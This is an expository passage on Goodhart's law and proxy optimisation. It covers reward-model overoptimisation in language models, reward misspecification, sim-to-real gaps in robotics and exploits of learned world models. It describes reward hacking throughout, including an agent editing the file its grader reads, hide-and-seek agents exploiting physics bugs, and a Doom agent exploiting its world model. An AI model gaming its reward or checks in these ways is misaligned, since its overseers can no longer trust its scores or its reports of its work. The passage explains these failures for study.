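A shared omission is a different problem from bad luck. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the candidates in the earlier example, instead of being worth 50, exploits a bug in the simulator, so that it scores about 90 but is really worth 10.

| Candidates tested | Best score without the bug | Chance that the search finds the bug | Average true value of the winner |
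|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1% | 49.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 10% | 46.2 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 63% | 24.7 |
| 10,000 | 69 | over 99.9% | 10.0 |

With chance errors alone, a longer search wastes effort and inflates expectations, but the winner is no worse than before. With the bug, a longer search makes the winner worse. Retesting with fresh errors exposes a lucky candidate, whose score drops back to about 50. A candidate that exploits the bug scores 90 again on every run, so the problem stays hidden until someone tries it outside that simulator. Reinforcement learning may find the bug much sooner than the table suggests, because it builds on whatever has raised the score so far instead of sampling policies blindly.

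People often discuss these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four types to overcome, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it. Both can be right, because shrinkage corrects the forecast without removing the noise from the measure.

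In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that works only in ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design range. Similarly, if engineers fit a simulator's friction model to slow movements, a policy rewarded for speed will leave the range where the model works.

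*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Test scores correlate with learning, but a teacher who alters the scores raises the measure without any learning. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the categories overlap. When an agent edits the file its grader reads, the failure is causal because the agent manipulates the measure, but it is also adversarial because the agent was trained to raise the score.

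### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, researchers at OpenAI, measured the whole course of the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers commonly train a *reward model* on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, then optimise a language model for the reward model's score. Checking the result at every stage would take a great many human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise for a proxy's score and check the gold score at any stage.

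They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the language model writes $n$ answers, and the system returns the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they tracked $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score, measured from its starting point, followed these curves:

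$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole improvement is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

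Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. Here the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that starting point, though this finding may depend on the training settings.

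"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart. The argument for the second link is that normally distributed noise would keep the gold score below the proxy's prediction but would never make it fall. Since the gold score did fall, something other than such noise must have contributed. The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so the curves leave out any errors in its scores.

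### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent instead of the amount of optimisation. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

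In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size. In one task, cars joined a motorway, and the flawed reward was average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the average journey became much longer because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. The results for smaller networks gave little warning of this. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that compared a suspect policy with a trusted one, and each did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

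Finer control and more training could have the same effect as size. More ability was not always harmful, though. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving without shooting also made larger networks score more game points, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.)

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size. Their 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But two sizes are too few to show a trend, and an abrupt change of strategy like the one on the slip road could easily occur outside the range they tested.

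### The geometry, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by its discounted visit frequencies, the $d_\pi(s,a)$ in the exact formula for the gap, so the policy's value is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards. All achievable sets of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines the direction through it in which value rises fastest.

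Suppose that a room has a wall along its north side, and that the proxy reward increases towards the north-north-east and the true reward towards the north-north-west. Someone who follows the proxy from the middle of the room gains on both rewards at first, because the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. At the wall, they can still increase the proxy by moving east, but every step east lowers the true reward. The proxy is as accurate at the wall as it was in the middle of the room, but no available move now improves both rewards.

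To see how often this happens, they generated grids, trees and random environments, with pairs of true and proxy rewards at various angles to each other. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. A fall was less likely when the angle was smaller or when training gave less weight to future rewards.

The picture also gives a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. Moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at $\cos\varphi$ times its fastest rate. The true reward might fall once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. So the developer should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. In the room, with $\theta=45°$, the threshold is 71%. Walking east along the wall raises the proxy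 at only 38% of its fastest rate, so the walker should stop at the wall.

In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. It also depends on knowing $\theta$, and if the real angle is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a fall is essential.

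### Later results for language models

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists in reinforcement learning, direct alignment and selection among finished answers.

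Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that when a system selects among $n$ finished answers, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If quality rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score increases, there can be several turning points. The result holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. In that case, a developer who has both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers can use the paper's algorithm to search for the best $n$. The algorithm can also tune a softer rule that picks among the $n$ answers at random, with better odds for higher scores.

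How much optimisation a proxy can bear depends on the data behind it. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no neat formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Part of the reasoning is simple. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about any others, so no method can do better than pick the best of those $2M$. If quality is normally distributed, the best of $2M$ answers exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$, where $\sigma$ is now the spread in quality. This is the formula for the optimizer's curse again, except that here it limits a real gain.

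In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The returns from more data also diminish steeply. If the law is taken at face value, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

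Developers can also collect fresh labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) suggests that the benefit can be brief. When the proxy learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, each update realigned it with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

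### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Optimising a proxy is safe at any strength if the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, this means the angle between the two rewards is zero. A proxy for a complicated goal will rarely meet that condition.

Suppose a score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The shrinkage formula then applies however high the score goes. If the true value and the error have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true value on average, so more selection always helps, although by less than it appears to.

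Heavy-tailed errors, among which extreme values are fairly common, remove this protection. A normal error is more than five standard deviations above the mean about once in 3.5 million draws. With a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, this happens about once in 600. Among 1,000 candidates, one or two will then have errors that large. If true values are normal with the same standard deviation, the best of them will be only about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The highest score will therefore usually belong to a candidate with a huge error and an unremarkable true value. As the number of candidates grows, this becomes almost certain, and the winner's true value falls back towards the average.

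*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies. Another reason the simulator bug in the earlier table is harmful is that the candidates with the largest errors are also the worst ones.

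Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, but still high, and it was negative only in the motorway task that used average speed as the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* argues that, under simplifying assumptions, training on the proxy should raise the true reward if the two correlate positively across a model's current answers. But each update changes the answers, so a developer who relies on the correlation has to keep measuring it during training.

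## Physics simulators and the robots trained in them

A physics simulator combines many approximations, and a policy can exploit any of them. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, sort the resulting errors into four groups: dynamics (how things move), perception, actuation (how motors respond to commands) and system design. They don't think a simulator has to match the world exactly, because a policy that tolerates the differences can still work on a real robot.

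### Why contact is hard

Most robot simulators treat objects and robot parts as perfectly rigid. Real surfaces deform when they touch, friction depends on how fast they slide, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. A tiny error can determine which of these happens and change everything that follows.

In the simplest friction law, a contact holds as long as the sideways force is at most $\mu f_n$, where $f_n$ is the force pressing the surfaces together and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If two fingers each squeeze an object with 5 newtons, the grip can hold about 510 grams in a simulator that sets $\mu$ to 0.5, but only about 460 grams in reality if the true value is 0.45. The real hand would therefore drop a 480-gram object that the simulated hand can hold.

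Simulators also take shortcuts to run fast. They reduce an area of contact to a few points, simplify the friction law, and often replace a hard surface with a stiff spring that pushes overlapping objects apart. To keep a 1-kilogram object from sinking more than 0.1 millimetres into the floor, the spring needs a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre. The object then vibrates so quickly that a simple simulator becomes unstable if it advances by more than about 6 milliseconds at a time. For a 10-gram object pressed down with the same force, the limit is about 0.6 milliseconds. Softer springs allow longer steps but let objects sink further into each other.

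Different physics engines make different compromises. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports notable differences when a policy trained in one engine ran in another, even with only rigid objects. It also notes that simulators often underestimate friction, so the learned commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving.

Other errors in the dynamics come from changes in the robot that simulators rarely model. Joints wear, motors heat up, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which leaves less torque for fast movements.

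### Motors, sensors and timing

Real gears also have some play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or limit commands in ways the robot's users can't inspect.

Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion that fast movement causes. Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects and become less accurate with distance, while many simulators add the same random noise everywhere. Depth images still tend to transfer better than colour images, which are harder to render realistically.

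System design covers the software and procedures around the robot. On a real robot, messages can arrive late or not at all, and safety systems stop the robot in situations where the simulation would continue. Simulated rewards may also depend on information that no real sensor provides, such as the exact moment of a collision.

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap test of several of these differences that uses video games instead of a robot. The agent watches another computer's screen through a camera and presses keys through an emulated keyboard. In simulation the game pauses until the agent has chosen an action, but the real game keeps running. An agent trained in simulation lost 1,160% of human-level performance when moved to the real setup. A loss above 100% is possible because agents can score many times higher than people in simulated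 games. An agent trained directly on the real setup reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. The camera also added blur, reflections and flicker, so we can't tell from the total loss how much was due to timing.

### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The playground contained walls, boxes and ramps, and the agents could move many of these objects or lock them in place. According to OpenAI, hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

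The first playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes a game of hiders and seekers in an enclosed playground. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach. A seeker then dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, rode it across the floor to the fort and jumped in.

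Box surfing was possible because the simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not it was touching the ground. A real walker has to push against the ground, which someone standing on a box can't do. The hiders eventually responded to box surfing by learning to lock every box and ramp before the seekers could move.

The hiders also found they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so the ramp could probably overlap the wall far enough for the engine to push it out on the far side.

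Changing the reward for hiding would not have prevented either trick, because getting rid of a ramp does help the hiders. The simulator allowed actions that would be impossible in the real world.

### Measuring the gap

One simple measurement doesn't need a new run on the robot. Engineers take a recorded real run, replay its commands in the simulator, and compare the states at each step. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as the average squared distance between them:

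$$E_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2$$

This tests the simulator only along the recorded path. A recording of careful driving, for example, doesn't show what happens when the robot hits a wall.

To find out whether better simulated scores mean better real ones, researchers test several policies in both places. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average scores, then

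$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that the real scores rise in nearly a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are almost no help in predicting the real ones.

Kadian and colleagues used it to check the simulator behind a 2019 navigation competition. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts and scanned each into the simulator. They then tested nine policies on the same five routes in each layout, three times in the simulator and three times on a small wheeled robot. Of the 810 runs, the 405 on the robot took 40.5 hours.

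With the competition's settings, nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in reality than in simulation.

One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stopped whenever its bumper touched something. Many game engines allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human players. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a shortcut through the wall.

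Two policies trained with sliding each scored 0.80 for route length in simulation, close to the best policy's 0.81. On the real robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.61, while the best policy scored 0.74.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the policies with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of motor noise. Turning off both sliding and noise gave the highest correlations, 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and only five pairs of policies still changed order. Real motors are noisy, so the researchers suspect their noise model was wrong.

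The improvement may be smaller for other policies and rooms, because the researchers reported it on the same ones they had used to choose the best of 22 settings. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scans. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

A high SRCC doesn't mean a small gap, because a simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount still gets a correlation of 1. The SRCC also doesn't show how serious a wrong ranking would be, so robotics researchers often report the *mean maximum rank violation* too. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated scenes automatically, uses both. To calculate the violation, researchers find the largest real difference in score between each policy and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these differences over all policies.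 If three policies really succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time, the violation is about 1 point when the simulator swaps the first two and about 25 points when it swaps the last two.

### Can simulated tests rank real robots?

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared how five such policies ranked in three simulators with how they ranked on a real robot arm. The nine tasks were tabletop actions such as picking up, turning and opening objects. The researchers varied the scene's appearance and layout, the objects, and the wording of the instruction, and made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

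They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

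VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. A developer therefore can't judge a simulator by its average alone. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real attempts per task for each kind of change, or about 45 over nine tasks. With that many attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

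A little training in the simulator made the rankings more accurate. A policy trained on other images and movements may do badly in a simulator just because the simulator is unfamiliar. When the researchers trained each policy on 10 simulated demonstrations per task, REALM's average correlation rose to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator.

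Simulated results track real ones more closely on simpler tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated picking test with 752 real picking trials and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but had fewer real trials behind them and larger uncertainty.

*X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates for general manipulation, but 0.74 when all its tasks are included. Both figures compare one policy's results across tasks, so they measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are harder, not which of two policies is better. Similar success rates can also hide differences in behavior. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but did it differently in simulation.

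### Adjusting the simulator or varying it

*System identification* tries to make the simulator match a particular robot. It usually has four steps:

1. Engineers run the robot through a set of movements and record the commands and the results.
2. They replay the commands in the simulator.
3. They adjust masses, friction, delays and other settings until the simulated movements match.
4. They train a policy, try it on the robot, and use any new mismatch to adjust the settings again.

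Tuning a simulator's parameters can't add physics that its model leaves out. For example, an arm modeled as rigid won't bend, whatever mass it is given. Engineers also have to repeat some of the tuning as the robot wears or when they change simulators.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) called system identification time-consuming and error-prone. They tried domain randomisation instead, hoping that a model trained on enough different simulations would treat the real world as one more variation.

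The neural network's task was to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, a program randomly changed the positions and textures of the objects, the lighting, the camera angle and the number of distracting objects. The textures were random colours, gradients and checks that looked nothing like real materials. Colour and lighting therefore gave no clue to the object's position, so the network had to rely on the object's shape and size.

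After training on hundreds of thousands of such images, the network located objects in real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The network was still accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects among clutter. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) later measured the effect of randomising textures. In its test with a cube, this cut the error on real images from 7.55 to 2.52 centimetres.

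In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to physics as well as images. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Their simulator was crude in some ways. It turned the joints directly, although tendons move the real hand, and it treated the soft contact between fingers and block as rigid.

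At the start of each simulated run, the program multiplied the masses by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by one between 0.7 and 1.3, and joint damping by one between 0.3 and 3. It also changed gravity slightly. During the run it added delays, noise and small random pushes. The policy had a memory, so it could use its first few movements to estimate how heavy the block was or how fast a finger responded, and then adapt.

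The researchers also did not use the hand's touch sensors, because their readings depend on conditions such as air pressure and temperature that are hard to simulate. The policy worked on the real hand without any training on it. But training in simulation used 384 computers with 16 processor cores each, plus a machine with eight graphics processors, and generated about two years of simulated experience every hour.

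Someone still had to choose the ranges. OpenAI's 2019 follow-up, which used the hand on a Rubik's Cube, automated this by starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy succeeded. Training has also become much faster. In *Isaac Gym* (2021), which runs the physics on graphics processors, a policy made 37 successful block rotations in a row after 2.5 hours of training on a version of the 2018 task. But the developers left out the delays and the play in the gears, and didn't try the policy on a real hand.

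Domain randomisation has drawbacks besides the extra computing. A policy that must work on both slippery and rough surfaces may become too cautious on either. Each extra random setting also multiplies the combinations to cover, so Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few that matter. If too few simulators are sampled, the simulation optimisation bias described earlier makes the policy look better than it is. The policy also won't learn to cope with a bending arm if none of the variations includes one.

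### Other ways to transfer a policy

*Learned corrections* account for physics that the original model can't represent. Researchers record how the robot moves, replay the same commands in the simulator, and train a neural network to predict the difference between the real and simulated movement. They then add this prediction to the simulator's output at every step. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that correct the air forces on fast drones, the bending of soft robot arms and the uncertain results of contact. Another version changes the commands instead, so that a movement learned in simulation produces the intended result on the robot. Both versions need real recordings, and the corrections may be wrong for movements unlike the recorded ones.

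*Teacher-student training* uses information that only a simulator can provide. A teacher policy first learns with exact data on things like friction, the terrain and the robot's speed. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the real robot's cameras and joint sensors. Copying the teacher is easier than learning by trial and error from poor sensor data.

Copying the teacher can fail if the teacher relies on information the student can't infer. A teacher that sees a patch of ice will step around it, but a student that can't see the ice needs to walk more carefully everywhere. Some researchers therefore let the student learn from its own rewards as well as from the teacher. A related method, rapid motor adaptation, trains a network to infer hidden conditions from recent movements, so the robot can adjust while it walks.

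*Real-to-sim reconstruction* builds a simulation of a particular place from photographs, video or scans. Software first recovers the shapes of the objects, then identifies which parts move and how, adds physical properties such as mass and friction, and renders the scene from new viewpoints. Shape and appearance are easier to recover than movement and physical properties, because photographs and video don't show how far a closed drawer opens or how heavy a box is. Aljalbout and colleagues report that current methods for finding moving parts still leave a considerable gap.

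*Co-training* mixes simulated runs with demonstrations on the real robot. The simulated data add variety, and the policy learns from the real data how its cameras and motors actually behave. Collecting real data takes people's and robots' time, but a small amount can help a lot. The 2023 cube test used the two kinds of data one after the other instead of mixing them. A network first learned from simulated images, and fine-tuning it on real ones cut its error to 0.14 centimetres, far below the error with simulated images alone.

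If a policy trained in simulation fails on the real robot, the simulator may still help decide what the robot should try. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a puck. A policy trained in simulation to solve the task failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train several policies that moved the puck around in different ways. The real robot ran these policies, learned the task from the resulting data, and succeeded in all six trials. Touching the puck takes less precision than pushing it to the right place, so simulator errors affect these policies less. For a restricted class of decision problems, they also proved that this approach can reach a level of real-world performance that direct transfer can't guarantee. However, the robot has to learn by trial and error in the real world.

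### When realism makes learning harder

Work on transfer can also get in the way of learning. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, drawing on experience with Apollo, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik, where several of them work.

They complain in part that once a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching to another takes too much engineering time. They call this simulator lock-in. The team then avoids research that its simulator doesn't support, even if another would handle it easily.

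Large robots are also harder to train for a physical reason. Early in training, a policy commands random joint positions to find what works. In a light robot, the resulting jerky movements soon turn into small steps. A large robot needs stiffer control to hold up its limbs. If engineers scale a robot by a factor $c$, its mass grows as $c^3$ and the length of its limbs as $c$, so the required stiffness grows as $c^4$. The maximum torque of its motors grows only as $c^3$. A robot twice as tall therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so the same random command takes up twice the share of its motors' maximum torque. The motors quickly reach their limits, and the policy learns little. Lower stiffness makes learning easier, but the resulting policy doesn't transfer to the real robot.

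Their solution separates the two problems. They first train a walking policy in an easy simulator with low stiffness, no joint friction, no delay and no torque limits, while a second network learns to predict the robot's next position. They then train a new policy in the realistic simulator and reward it for following the predicted motion. The new policy can use different motor commands from the first to produce that motion. It then runs on Apollo without further training.

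This is a plausible way around the problem, and it worked on one robot. The paper doesn't compare its training time or success rate with the usual method, so it doesn't show how much realism was holding the robot back. The approach also still needs a carefully matched simulator for the second stage.

### Walking and handling objects in 2026

Simulation has been most successful for movement. Policies trained in simulation let four-legged robots cross difficult ground and two-legged robots walk, and they have beaten human champions at drone racing. Morgenstein and colleagues say that developers of legged robots now rely less on very wide randomisation and more on careful system identification. Developers usually train many of these robots in simulation and deploy them without further learning.

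Manipulation has progressed too, with successful transfer in assembly, rearranging objects and turning them in the hand. But it depends more heavily than walking on contact, which is the part of physics that simulators handle worst. A walking robot mostly makes contact through its own feet, whose shape and material its engineers know, and it can often correct a bad step with the next one. A robot in a kitchen has to handle objects whose weight, stiffness and friction nobody has measured, and it may not be able to correct a mistake such as dropping a glass.

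Many general-purpose manipulation policies therefore learn mainly from demonstrations on real robots, and their developers use simulators largely for testing. Some developers are also trying learned video models in place of hand-built physics. Aljalbout and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, which makes simulators, think simulation has untapped potential but say it is unclear whether it will remain a major tool for developing robots.

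## World models and simulated people as environments

A world model is a neural network trained to act as a simulator, using recordings of actions and their results. Engineers who write a physics simulator know many of its faults in advance because they choose its simplifications, but nobody writes a world model's rules, so its faults aren't known in advance in the same way. Its errors tend to be largest in situations with few recordings, and an optimiser may end up in those situations.

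The simplest learned model is a table of counts. Luo and colleagues describe how to fill one in:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}C(s,a,s'')}$$

Here $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$ in the recordings. Suppose 500 different actions each work 30% of the time. With 400 recorded attempts at each, almost every estimate falls between 23% and 37%. With four attempts at each, about four of the 500 actions will have worked every time. An agent that searches the table for the best action will pick one of those four and expect it never to fail, but the action will fail 70% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the noise now depends on where the agent goes.

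If nobody has tried an action, the designer has to choose a default for its entry in the table. An algorithm called R-MAX assumes that any action with too few attempts earns the highest possible reward. This leads the agent to try the action in the real environment, and the new data correct the table. An agent that trains entirely inside the model can't check the assumption this way, so it needs a pessimistic default. A neural network has no empty entries where the designer could put a default, because it produces a prediction for every state and action, including those unlike anything in its data.

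### The game in which monsters stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs is above 750.

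The agent had three components:

- V, for vision, compresses each picture into 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, predicts the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and its own hidden state, which is a running summary of what has happened so far. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.
- C, the controller, chooses the action. It has only 1,088 parameters, compared with about 4.4 million in V and 1.7 million in M.

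Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random and trained V and then M on them. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the version of C that survived longest inside M. C received no input from the game during this search. M supplied 64 numbers, C chose an action, and M supplied the next 64.

In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing a single fireball. C could also move in a way that made a fireball disappear after it had begun to form, and neither effect is possible in the real game.

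The trick depended partly on what C could observe. A human player sees only the screen, but C received M's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to the internal memory of a game engine. C's actions also helped determine the next hidden state, so the search could find movements that pushed M into states that produced no fireballs. Dharna and colleagues write that a learned model's blind spots become new laws of physics for the agent. Policies that exploit these blind spots usually visit situations far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

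To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model less predictable. M gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as one where a monster fires and one where it doesn't. A setting called the temperature controls how often the simulation follows the less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
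|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, then did slightly worse than a random policy in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game. Fireballs moved erratically, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Tricks that worked reliably were harder to find, so the controllers that survived had mostly learned to dodge. At 1.30, the model was too difficult for the controller to learn much.

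Scores in the model fell as the temperature rose, so they did not indicate which temperature was best. Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to find it. The results also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best setting.

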